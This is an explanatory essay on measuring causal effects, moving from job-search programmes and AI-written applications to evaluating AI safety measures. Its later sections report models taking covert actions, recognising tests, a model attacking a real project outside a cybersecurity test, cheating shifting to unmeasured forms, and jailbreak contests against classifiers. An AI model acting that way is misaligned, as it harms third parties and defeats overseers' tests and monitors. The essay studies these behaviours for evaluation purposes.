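For the whole sample, nearly all of the apparent benefit reflected a loss to people who were not offered the programme. The evidence for that loss of 2.1 points is moderate, because it is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence is stronger for weak labour markets (defined by Crépon and colleagues as areas with above-median unemployment), among people who entered the experiment between April and July 2008 and were looking for work as the recession began. An ordinary trial would have shown the programme's best results in those areas, where it did the most harm to people who were not offered it.

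The researchers had expected more displacement in weak markets, because in a recession employers' demand for workers limits employment more than job seekers' effort does. Searching harder displaces nobody if firms create new jobs in response, but if the number of jobs is fixed, every job gained this way is one that someone else doesn't get. Most labour markets are somewhere in between. The researchers had not expected the difference between men and women, and found no solid explanation for it.

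Displacement should grow with the share of people treated. The estimated losses to the untreated rose from 1.2 points in markets where 25% of eligible graduates were treated to 2.6 points at 50% and 3.9 points at 75%, but the estimates are so imprecise that the increase could easily be chance. Eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young job seekers, so moving from a 25% market to a 75% market raised the treated share of all young job seekers by less than 10 points.

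Displacement should also be worse in occupations where graduates mainly compete with each other. In those occupations, displacement was about three times the average for fixed-term contracts of at least six months, but not for long-term jobs in general.

The gains didn't last. After 12 months, people offered the programme were only 1 percentage point more likely to have a long-term job than others in the same markets, and after 20 months they were slightly less likely. The programme seems to have put people ahead of other jobseekers for a few months.

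Crépon and colleagues also estimated the programme's effect per 1,000 people who took part. Compared with non-participants in the same markets, 57 participants had found long-term jobs because of the programme. Compared with people in markets that had no programme, the figure was 36. But for every 1,000 participants, there were about 2,300 eligible non-participants in the same markets, and an estimated 48 of them had lost out on a job because of the programme. The estimated overall effect was therefore a net loss of 12 jobs, although the margin of error easily includes zero.

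The program cost €585 more per person than the usual service. Without the 0% markets, the researchers would have concluded that €100,000 bought 9.7 extra jobs, or about €10,000 for each job found some four months early. When they included those markets, they found no sign that the money bought any extra jobs. Even this result may overstate the program's benefit, because they had no data on older or less educated job seekers, who could also have lost jobs to the participants.

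### Later experiments in Sweden and Denmark

A Swedish experiment covered all kinds of newly unemployed people, not only graduates. Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2019), in *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?*, randomly chose 36 of 72 employment offices to offer extra meetings with caseworkers, then randomly selected people within those offices. The programme raised the exit rate from unemployment by 4.6% for treated people and lowered it by 3.8% for untreated people.

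Untreated people probably did worse because of competition for jobs. Cheung and colleagues checked whether caseworkers had less time for them and found no sign of it. The distinction matters because a government can hire caseworkers more easily than it can create vacancies. The treated benefited mainly because caseworkers pointed them to suitable openings early, and the jobs they took were no longer available to the untreated.

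*Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (Gautier, Muller and colleagues, 2018) studies a Danish programme that two counties tested by assigning people according to their day of birth. It compares both groups with people in other counties, using the year before the experiment to remove fixed differences. After three months, the share of people who had left unemployment was 5.9 points higher among the treated, and 3.3 points lower among the untreated, than it would have been without the programme. Comparing only the two groups would therefore give an effect of 9.2 points, over a third of which came from the losses of the untreated. The two counties had volunteered, so this evidence is weaker than the French or Swedish evidence. The loss also didn't last, and after a year the untreated were doing slightly better than the comparison with other counties predicted.

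Neither experiment included a market where everyone was treated, so both teams used economic models to predict the effect of a full roll-out. The Swedish model, adapted from the Danish one, predicts that unemployment would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. The Danish model predicts that it would rise by about half a point and that the programme would leave society worse off, although an ordinary cost-benefit calculation had favoured it. In the published Swedish study, Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2025) conclude that the overall assessment depends partly on how many new vacancies firms open in response. The experiments are good evidence that displacement happens, but the predictions for a whole country are much less certain.

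The experiment most relevant to AI is probably the test of automated advice in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022). Every Danish recipient of unemployment benefits has to log in to an official website each week. The researchers randomly varied what the site showed about 92,000 of them: personalised information on vacancies, suggestions of other suitable occupations, both or neither. They also varied the share of people in each region who got advice.

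Where fewer than half of job seekers got advice, either kind raised their earnings and hours by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, a later summary by the same researchers in IZA World of Labor, puts the gain at more than 5%. In both versions, the gain disappeared where more than three quarters of job seekers got advice.

This time the advice harmed other people who received it, because it sent similar people towards the same occupations, where they competed with each other. People without advice did no worse when more of their neighbours had it, and may even have done slightly better because they faced less competition in other occupations. A trial that treated 10% of job seekers would have found a real gain with no harm to the control group, but a government that then gave the advice to everybody would probably have seen no gain.

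### AI and fixed prizes

Chatbots could have the same effect when many people use them to compete for a fixed number of jobs, grants or university places. According to *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, employers on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within minutes of posting a job. Suppose all 60 applicants have an equal chance, 1.67%, and AI doubles one applicant's chance to 3.33%. The other 59 then have a chance of 1.64% each. Without an enormous sample, an experiment would show the gain for the applicant with AI but miss the small losses to the others, which add up to exactly the same amount. If all 60 applicants use AI, each applicant's chance returns to 1.67%.

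Applications also help employers choose between candidates, and AI may make them less useful for that. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied an AI tool for writing cover letters on a large online labour platform. Access to the tool made letters match job posts more closely and increased callbacks. After the tool's introduction, however, the correlation between a close match and a callback fell by 51%, and employers paid more attention to applicants' work histories. Early users may have gained partly because employers still took a well-matched letter as a sign of effort or skill. If so, their advantage should shrink as the tool spreads, and newcomers with no work history could end up worse off than before.

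Two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written without it. The paper concludes that AI makes letters less informative and could make the matching of workers to employers less efficient. In that case the total effect would be negative, because the same number of jobs would go to less suitable people.

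A platform could test this with the French design. It could randomly assign each category of work a share of applicants to be offered the tool (none, a quarter, half or all), then compare total hires and clients' satisfaction across categories. It couldn't test this by measuring callbacks only among people who have the tool.

When people use AI, one person's gain often doesn't require another's loss. For example, a developer can finish a program sooner without making anyone else finish one later. But somebody usually has to check the work, and the extra checking may fall to people in the control group.

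Suppose each of ten developers finishes 10 pieces of work a week, and a trial gives AI to five of them. With the tool, each of the five could finish 14, but the whole team has to review the extra work, which reduces everyone's output by one piece a week. The five with AI therefore finish 13 each, and the other five finish 9. The naive estimate of the effect, the difference between the two groups, is 4 pieces per person, but the team's average has risen only from 10 to 11. If the company then gave AI to everyone and reviewing took twice as much time, the average would be 12, rather than the 14 expected from the naive estimate.

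Assigning AI to whole teams would avoid this error, provided the teams review only their own work. An employer may also be able to fix the underlying problem by adding reviewers or automating some checks, as an employment service can by hiring more caseworkers. That wouldn't help with job applications, where the number of jobs is fixed.

### Marginal risk

The same problem arises in reverse with safety measures, because a harm that one company prevents may happen anyway with another company's product. Suppose 100 people ask a model for help with an attack, and 30 would succeed with its help. The developer adds a filter that refuses all of them. Sixty switch to a freely downloadable model that gives them a 25% chance of success, 30 carry on without AI and have a 10% chance, and 10 give up. The expected number of successful attacks is then 15 + 3 = 18. The developer's records show 100 blocked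 requests, but the expected number of successful attacks has fallen by only 12. If everyone had switched to an equally good model, it would not have fallen at all.

The difference that one model makes, given everything else people could use, is its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a framework for assessing the marginal risk of models whose weights anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

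1. Specify the threat, including who would do what.
2. Assess the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that already exist.
4. Provide evidence of how much risk the open models add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied this to earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. They also argue that some disagreements arose because studies had covered different steps. A study may show that a model explains how to write convincing scam emails (part of step 4) without examining whether email filters would stop them anyway (step 3).

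Uplift trials have since provided some of the missing evidence, but the control groups in the two 2026 biology studies had no access to AI, so the studies didn't measure how much one company's model adds to the models people can already download.

Marginal risk is the right measure for one developer's decision, but it can mislead an industry or a government. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of success if either of two equally good models will help, and a 10% chance if neither will. Withdrawing one model leaves the chance at 30% because the attacker can use the other, so each developer can truthfully say that its model adds no risk. Withdrawing both would cut the chance by 20 percentage points, and a government that can bind both developers should use that figure.

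Some developers' safety policies have taken rivals' releases into account in this way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would still have to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic said that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

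These clauses make sense if the rival has published its model's weights, since nobody can then take the model back. They are harder to defend if the rival runs the model on its own servers, because it could still add safeguards later. If a second company has relaxed its safeguards in the meantime, the ones the rival adds will prevent much less harm. Both clauses also left the developer to judge its own marginal risk when it would have a commercial reason to find that risk small.

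### Italy's block of ChatGPT

How much a restriction achieves depends on how many people get around it. One test came on April 1, 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 users of the software-hosting site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France before and after the block.

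Their preferred measure of output was whether a developer released a new version of some software that day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days, relative to the other countries. That is a fall of around 50%, since about 2.4% of these users released anything on an average day. There was no significant difference over the next three business days.

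Internet users in Italy also looked for ways round the block. The researchers used other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without the block, and found significant increases in Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, a tool for browsing anonymously. They think developers' output probably fell because people spent time getting round the block instead of working.

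The 50% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9% to 91%. The researchers examined four measures of output in two groups of users over those two days, and this was the only one of the eight results significant at the 5% level. With that many tests, one such result could easily be due to chance. The quick recovery could mean that developers regained access to ChatGPT, switched to something else or never depended on it much.

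Programmers could easily have switched to other tools. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, notes that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the chatbots Claude and Bard were still available. The block therefore measured what ChatGPT added to those tools, much as a refusal by one model tests only what that model adds to the others.

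*Beyond Code* (2025) used a different measure and estimated that the block immediately reduced Italian developers' productivity by 8.7%. The paper notes that this average includes people who bypassed the block, so it understates the effect of losing access. If half of the developers had kept using ChatGPT as before, the effect on the other half would have been about 17%. This is the same calculation that converts the effect of access into the effect of use. The true share is unknown because the search and Tor data cover all internet users in Italy, not just developers. For judging the block as a policy, 8.7% is still the relevant estimate, because some people would bypass any future block too.

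The Italian evidence suggests that people quickly look for ways around a restriction on something useful and legal. It is weaker evidence about misuse, because a VPN gets a user past a national block but not past a model's refusal, and a developer with a deadline has a much stronger reason to persist than someone briefly considering a scam.

### The reply from crime prevention

Criminologists have faced the same objection for decades. If a city puts better locks on one housing estate, burglars might go to the next one. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a particular crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved. Displacement appeared in 26% of them, while in 27% crime also fell outside the target, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Thirteen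 of the studies had enough data to compare displacement to nearby areas with the direct effect. When crime did move to those areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area.

One likely reason is that many offenders commit crimes when they see an easy opportunity and don't have a fixed number to commit. Benefits may spread because offenders don't know exactly where the new measures end. AI users might react similarly. If one company closes someone's account, that person may assume that the other companies are watching too. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate may give up after the first refusal.

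The 26% isn't an estimate of the share of crime that moves. An evaluation can miss displacement because it has too little data, or because offenders moved beyond the area studied or turned to a different kind of crime. Switching is also probably easier with AI. A burglar has to get to know a new neighbourhood, but a chatbot user can open another chatbot in a new browser tab. Running a large downloaded model is harder, since it takes some skill and hardware. Displacement is therefore likely to be low for casual misuse and high for well-funded attackers, so a single rate for all misuse would be wrong for both.

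Crime studies also show how displacement can mislead an evaluator who uses the nearest area as the comparison group. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 70 on an estate with new locks, rise from 100 to 110 on the estate next door, and stay at 100 in a similar district across town. An evaluator who uses the district across town as the comparison would find that the locks prevented 30 burglaries on the estate, but that ten of them moved next door, for a net reduction of 20. An evaluator who uses the estate next door would conclude that the locks prevented 40. The nearest area is usually the most similar, but it is also where burglars are most likely to go. The same problem arises when an evaluator compares misuse of a newly filtered model with misuse of its nearest competitor, because people blocked by the filter may switch to that competitor.

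### Measuring where misuse goes

An uplift study could measure switching directly. Researchers would give every participant the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and randomly assign each person a model that helps or one that refuses. Both groups could use anything else they found, including other models. Most uplift studies try to stop people from finding help elsewhere, but here researchers want to include its effect. The difference in success rates is the net effect of the refusal. Detecting a fall from 30% to 18%, as in the earlier example, would take about 230 people per group. The main weakness is that paid volunteers may persist longer than real offenders because they risk no punishment, or give up sooner because they have less to gain.

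Outside the laboratory, a developer could adapt the two-step design by treating languages as separate markets. In some randomly chosen languages, it could add a stricter scam filter to a random share of accounts, keeping its existing safeguards everywhere else. Scammers need to write in a language their victims understand, so the developer could use fraud reports from speakers of each language to see whether total harm had fallen, whichever model the scammers used. But few languages have good fraud statistics, and scammers could write in one language and translate their messages with another tool. The design would be unacceptable for biological weapons, where one success in the comparison group could be catastrophic.

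Companies could also pool their records. If one company tightens its safeguards on a known date, others could count similar requests in the weeks before and after. Suppose 1,000 people a week stop making such requests to that company, and its competitors receive 400 more of them a week than their earlier trends predict. That would suggest about 40% had switched, if each person made one request and nothing else changed. Requests to a model running on someone's own computer wouldn't appear in any company's records, so the true share could be higher.

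## Testing whether a technical safety intervention works

In one way, technical safety interventions are easier to test than job training, because a developer can run the same model on the same prompts with and without the intervention. The developer then knows both potential outcomes for every prompt, and nobody drops out or finds help elsewhere.

The average effect doesn't show how many harmful answers an intervention prevented and how many it caused. The developer can count both by comparing the answers to each prompt with and without the intervention. Suppose safety training reduces harmful answers from 200 to 150 on a set of 1,000 prompts. It may have prevented 50 harmful answers and caused none, or prevented 120 and caused 70. Model outputs are usually partly random, so the developer has to run each prompt several times. Otherwise some prompts will look better and others worse by chance.

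These comparisons can still mislead if the untreated model is the wrong baseline, or if the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use.

### Three comparisons for one model

On October 23, 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish by November 4. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. The released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The table compares this score with three others.

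| Compared with | Score | Difference for K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% | +47.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | −4.7 points |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% | −9.5 points |

Only the last row gives the effect of the removal on the model. The first row is a before-and-after comparison, which makes the removal look useless or harmful because it also includes the effect of further training. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text, and that the model improved in every area. Without the removal, the hacking score would have risen by 57.2 points. The removal reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

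The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that can exploit four in five of these flaws is still good at hacking.

The effect on attackers may be smaller than 9.5 points, because they can use another company's model. If DeepSeek's model was the best alternative, the removal lowered the best score available to them by 4.8 points, from 90.5% to 85.7%.

Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on hacking material again. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that a similar safeguard, filtering the training data of protein models, was effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). To test this for Kimi, Moonshot could give both versions the same extra training on hacking and measure the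 gap again. If the gap shrank from 9.5 points to 1, the removal would do little more than delay a determined attacker.

### Attacks that would have failed anyway

A filter's blocking rate is a gross outcome, and part of it is deadweight, because the model would have refused some attacks without the filter. Anthropic measured both parts for its Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The company generated 10,000 prompts designed to get past safeguards and ran them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of the attacks succeeded without the filter and 4.4% with it. The filter therefore raised the share blocked from 14% to 95.6%, a net effect of 81.6 percentage points.

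The full paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), repeats the comparison on a random sample of prompts from human testers, with a very different baseline.

| Prompts | Blocked without the filter | Blocked with the filter | Net effect | Cut in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 generated prompts | 14% | 95.6% | 81.6 points | 95% |
| Sample from human testers | 86% | 99.5% | 13.5 points | 96% |

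The higher blocking rate comes with a much smaller net effect because most of the human testers' prompts would have failed anyway. Even a version of the model with no safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to only about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training reduced that to about 14%. A company that reported only "99.5% blocked" would be taking credit for stopping many attacks that would have failed without the intervention.

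The relative reduction is almost the same in both rows, although the prompts differed and the versions of the filter probably did too. This makes it a better guide to the filter's effect on other attacks than the percentage-point reduction, for the same reason that ratios from uplift studies generalize better.

Developers often want to know how much each part of a system contributes, but the measured contribution can depend on the order in which they add the parts. On the human testers' prompts, filtering only what users asked reduced the attack success rate from 14% to 2%, and also filtering the answers reduced it to 0.5%. The second filter therefore reduced the rate by a further 1.5 percentage points, but it might have blocked far more attacks on its own, since here it could only block those the first filter had missed. To find out, developers would also need to test the second filter alone.

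Using the same prompts in both conditions also has a drawback, because real attackers learn from refusals and change their prompts. Anthropic allowed for this by inviting people to attack the guarded model. In a two-month contest, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one method to get answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody succeeded. In a public demonstration in February 2025, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a method Anthropic judged universal. Those four were 1.2% of the 339 people who had passed at least one question, but 0.03% of the 13,960 who had tried the demonstration.

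Everyone in these contests attacked a guarded model, so the results don't show how much effort the filter added. It added a lot if the same people would have broken an unguarded model in ten minutes, but little if they would have needed months. Anthropic could measure this by randomly giving some testers the unguarded model and comparing how many hours each group takes to first succeed, at least with harmless stand-ins for the forbidden questions.

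Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a 2026 version. Testers made 198,000 attempts to get past it over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. That is the lowest rate for any method Anthropic has tested, but the paper again gives no comparable rate for an unguarded model. The testers averaged nearly two attempts a minute, so many attempts were probably variations on each other and provide less evidence than independent ones would.

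A filter that refused every request would block all attacks, so evaluators also need to measure how a filter affects ordinary users. In the first public figures, the filter increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. The 2026 version refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of ordinary use and requires about 1% more computing. This is good evidence that the filter's drawbacks have shrunk, since a company can observe refusals of harmless requests directly, and they are much more common than successful attacks.

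### Safety scores that rise with capability

A new model can do better on a safety test because it is better at tests in general. The gain may be real, but it would have come with ordinary progress, so a developer shouldn't credit it to safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow capability, in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
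2. They combined these into one capability score for each model, a weighted sum of its standardised results. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination along which the models differ most. It captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

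The table shows some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −0.50 |
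| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68. ETHICS therefore looks like another capability benchmark, although the comparison is slightly unfair because a combined score is less noisy than a single test. The study's smaller correlations are also quite uncertain because it included only 26 models.

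Better models can still be safer when the correlation is high. Someone who asks a medical question, for example, is better off with a model that repeats fewer myths. But to show that a safety method works, a developer has to show a gain beyond the one that came with capability. Suppose a company's TruthfulQA score rises from 70 to 80, and other models as capable as its new one average 78. Eight of the ten points would be expected from the new model's capability, which leaves two for the company's new safety method. The other models have had some safety training too, so this calculation compares the company only with usual practice.

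Where safety scores correlate negatively with capability, a before-and-after comparison underestimates the intervention's effect. If sycophancy normally gets worse as models improve, a company whose score stays the same may have prevented a decline.

The choice of measure can also determine what a comparison detects. Ren and colleagues studied calibration, meaning whether a model that is 80% sure of its answers gets 80% of them right. The Brier score, a popular measure, combines calibration with accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy across chat models was 0.96, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. They note that the Brier score can work well for comparing two methods on the same model, where accuracy hardly changes, but is highly misleading for comparing different models.

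Later work found further problems with treating safety scores as interchangeable. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models quite differently. Some benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks for the same concept. One example is the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias that is often the only bias result in companies' recent announcements. Its questions describe a situation and ask something the description doesn't settle, such as whether the man or the woman is strong. A model may pick the man because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly and doesn't notice that the description doesn't give the answer.

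Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations don't prove the benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like bias may have several parts. Either way, an improvement on one benchmark is little evidence of improvement on another meant to measure the same concept. A claim about an intervention should therefore name the behaviour that changed, such as refusing fewer harmless requests, and not just "safety".

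Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show that some scores can even reward bad judgement. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents at work are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches). If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so

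F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2π ÷ (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which distinguished safe from unsafe records to some degree. Training that only made a model label everything unsafe could therefore raise its score.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives an agent a lower safety score the more of a harmful task it completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails looks safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was among the weakest on a science test, had the highest safety score of 18 models, at 0.89. It also recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. An intervention that damaged a model's ability to use tools could raise its AgentHarm score without making it more likely to refuse.

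Wang and colleagues also nearly drew a false conclusion from a small sample of models. Among the first seven they tested, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of all possible sets of seven would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

### Models that recognise a test

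People sometimes behave differently because they know they are being studied, which social scientists call the Hawthorne effect. A randomised comparison is still valid if both groups react equally, but not if the intervention changes how often subjects notice they are being studied. Safety training may teach a model to behave well, to recognise tests, or both. If it only taught the model to recognise tests, test results would improve but ordinary behaviour would stay the same.

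In 2025, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to test whether training could reduce scheming. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a written policy against scheming before they acted. The researchers then counted covert actions, such as deliberately hiding relevant information. The share of test runs with a covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, a roughly thirtyfold reduction in each. The comparison is close to ideal because the same models were tested with and without one extra stage of training. But OpenAI reports that rare serious failures remained, and warns that the models' increased awareness of being evaluated may have influenced the results.

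A simple formula shows how much awareness could matter:

covert rate = share of runs recognised as tests × rate in those runs + share not recognised × rate in those runs.

Suppose the model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and the training changed only how often it recognises one. The covert rate is then proportional to the share of runs that it doesn't recognise as tests. To explain the whole fall for o3, that share would have to shrink more than thirtyfold, such as from 90% to under 3%. If it shrank only from 90% to 50%, awareness would explain a fall from 13% to about 7%, and the rest would have to come from another effect of the training. Researchers can estimate these shares from the reasoning that models write before they act, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

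A large rise in awareness could hide a much smaller improvement. The invented rates below are consistent with the published results for o3.

| | Covert rate when it recognises a test | Covert rate when it doesn't | Share of tests recognised | Overall rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% | 16% | 25% | 13% |
| After training | 0.2% | 6% | 97% | 0.4% |

In this example the training works, but it reduces covert actions by less than two thirds when the model thinks the situation is real. The thirtyfold reduction occurs largely because the model recognises almost every test.

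To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the model's awareness themselves. They could run the trained and untrained versions in the same scenarios, adding or removing clues that the situation is a test. The difference between the versions in runs without such clues is the best guide to the effect of training in ordinary use. Comparing runs of one version with and without the clues also shows whether awareness causes better behaviour. Researchers can't learn this by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also offer the least incentive to misbehave.

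Telling a model that a situation is real may not be enough to prevent harmful behavior. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project that was not part of the test. AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the attack rate (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

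If the model believed the statement and attacked anyway, awareness hardly matters in this scenario. But the model may not have believed it, in which case the replay never changed the model's awareness and couldn't show the effect of changing it. Psychologists deal with this problem by first checking whether a manipulation changed people's beliefs, and only then interpreting its effect on their behavior.

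When AISI asked the model about such attacks separately, it often said that they would be harmful. A questionnaire about ethics would therefore have been a misleading guide to its behavior. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer or better at noticing tests, and attack rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

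Test awareness can also make a model behave worse in tests than it ordinarily would. A model that identifies its target as a simulation may attack it more readily than it would attack a real company. Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard correction to test results or assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured rate.

### When misbehaviour changes form

Training against one kind of misbehaviour can make another kind more common. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of difficult tasks in a way that the developer measures, and on 3% in a way that nobody measures. Training reduces measured cheating to 2%, but unmeasured cheating rises to 9% because the model can still benefit from cheating. The developer reports an 80% reduction, but total cheating has fallen only from 13% to 11% of tasks, assuming the two kinds never occur on the same task.

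This is displacement within a single model. It is most likely when training penalizes a particular act without changing what made the act worthwhile. It is less likely when the model misbehaved because it misinterpreted the instructions, since correcting the misinterpretation should reduce every form of the misbehavior.

Training can also make the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 runs and a monitor catches 80 of them. After training, it misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 runs and the monitor catches 10. The measured rate has fallen by 88%, but the true rate has fallen by only 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that its results on covert actions depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. If training changed how openly the models reasoned, the same monitor could miss more misbehaviour in the trained versions.

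Developers can look for both problems by measuring final results as well as individual acts. To detect cheating on programming tasks, they can check whether the finished program really works, however the model produced it. They can also ask reviewers to read a random sample of runs from both versions, without knowing which version produced each run, and to report anything wrong, including problems nobody had thought to count. Random sampling matters because the runs the monitor flagged would contain only the kinds of misbehaviour it already detects.

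### Comparing models from different companies

League tables of misbehaviour rates help customers choose a model, but they don't show which safety methods work. Models from two companies differ in size, training data, filters and instructions, and in how closely their training resembled the test, so a difference in their rates combines the effects of all of these.

Comparing Kimi with DeepSeek's model suggests that removing hacking material lowered Kimi's score by 4.7 points, half the true effect. If DeepSeek's model had scored 75%, the same comparison would have suggested that the removal made Kimi better at hacking.

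Models from one company can differ just as much. Wang and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B an AgentHarm safety score of 0.78 and its successor of the same size, Llama 3.3 70B, a score of 0.39. Someone comparing Meta with a rival could reach opposite conclusions depending on which model they picked. Adjusting for capability removes one difference between companies, but a company that invests heavily in one safety method probably invests in others too, and final scores alone can't separate their effects.

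### A sound test of a safety method

A developer can avoid most of these problems by training an untreated twin, a copy of the model that goes through everything except the intervention. For a filter, the twin is the same model with the filter switched off. For a training method, the developer has to copy the model just before the safety training and then treat both copies the same way apart from that training. Moonshot's version of K3.1 Pro without the removal is roughly such a twin.

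The twin alone doesn't show which feature of the intervention mattered. Removing hacking data also reduces the total amount of training, and adding training on a safety policy also gives the model more practice at following instructions. A placebo training run controls for these side effects, as a sugar pill does in a drug trial. It resembles the real intervention in length and form but leaves out the part that is supposed to work.

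For Kimi, the placebo could be a third version with the same amount of ordinary programming material removed. Suppose it scored 88% on the hacking test. Of the 9.5-point effect, 2.5 points would then be due to having less training data and 7 to losing the hacking material. For OpenAI's training against covert actions, the placebo could use the same scenarios with an unrelated policy, such as one on the format of reports. If the placebo also reduced covert actions, or made the model recognise more tests, practice with the scenarios would explain part of the effect.

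Training is partly random, since the order of the data and other chance choices depend on a starting number called a seed. Two models with identical training but different seeds can therefore get different scores. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and a developer trains k models with the intervention and k without it,

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × σ × √(2/k).

If σ is 3 points, the minimum detectable effect is about 12 points with one model of each kind and about 5 points with five of each. Running more prompts doesn't lower these figures. Anthropic's 10,000 prompts measure a single model's rate to within about a percentage point, but they don't measure how much that rate would differ in another training run. Moonshot's 9.5-point effect, which presumably comes from one model of each kind, is convincing only if σ is about 2 points or less.

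Most companies cannot train a frontier model five times. They can still estimate σ by training several small models, or by repeating only the final stage of training from the same partly trained model. Small models may vary more than large ones, and repeating one stage leaves out the variation from earlier stages. But a rough estimate of σ is much better than assuming it is zero.

Developers also need held-out tests, which they have not used for training or for choosing between versions. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a method, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest-scoring version will on average score nearly 4 points above its true level by luck. Testing that version again on fresh data removes this bias. The fresh test should also use new kinds of scenarios, because a model can learn the style of familiar ones.

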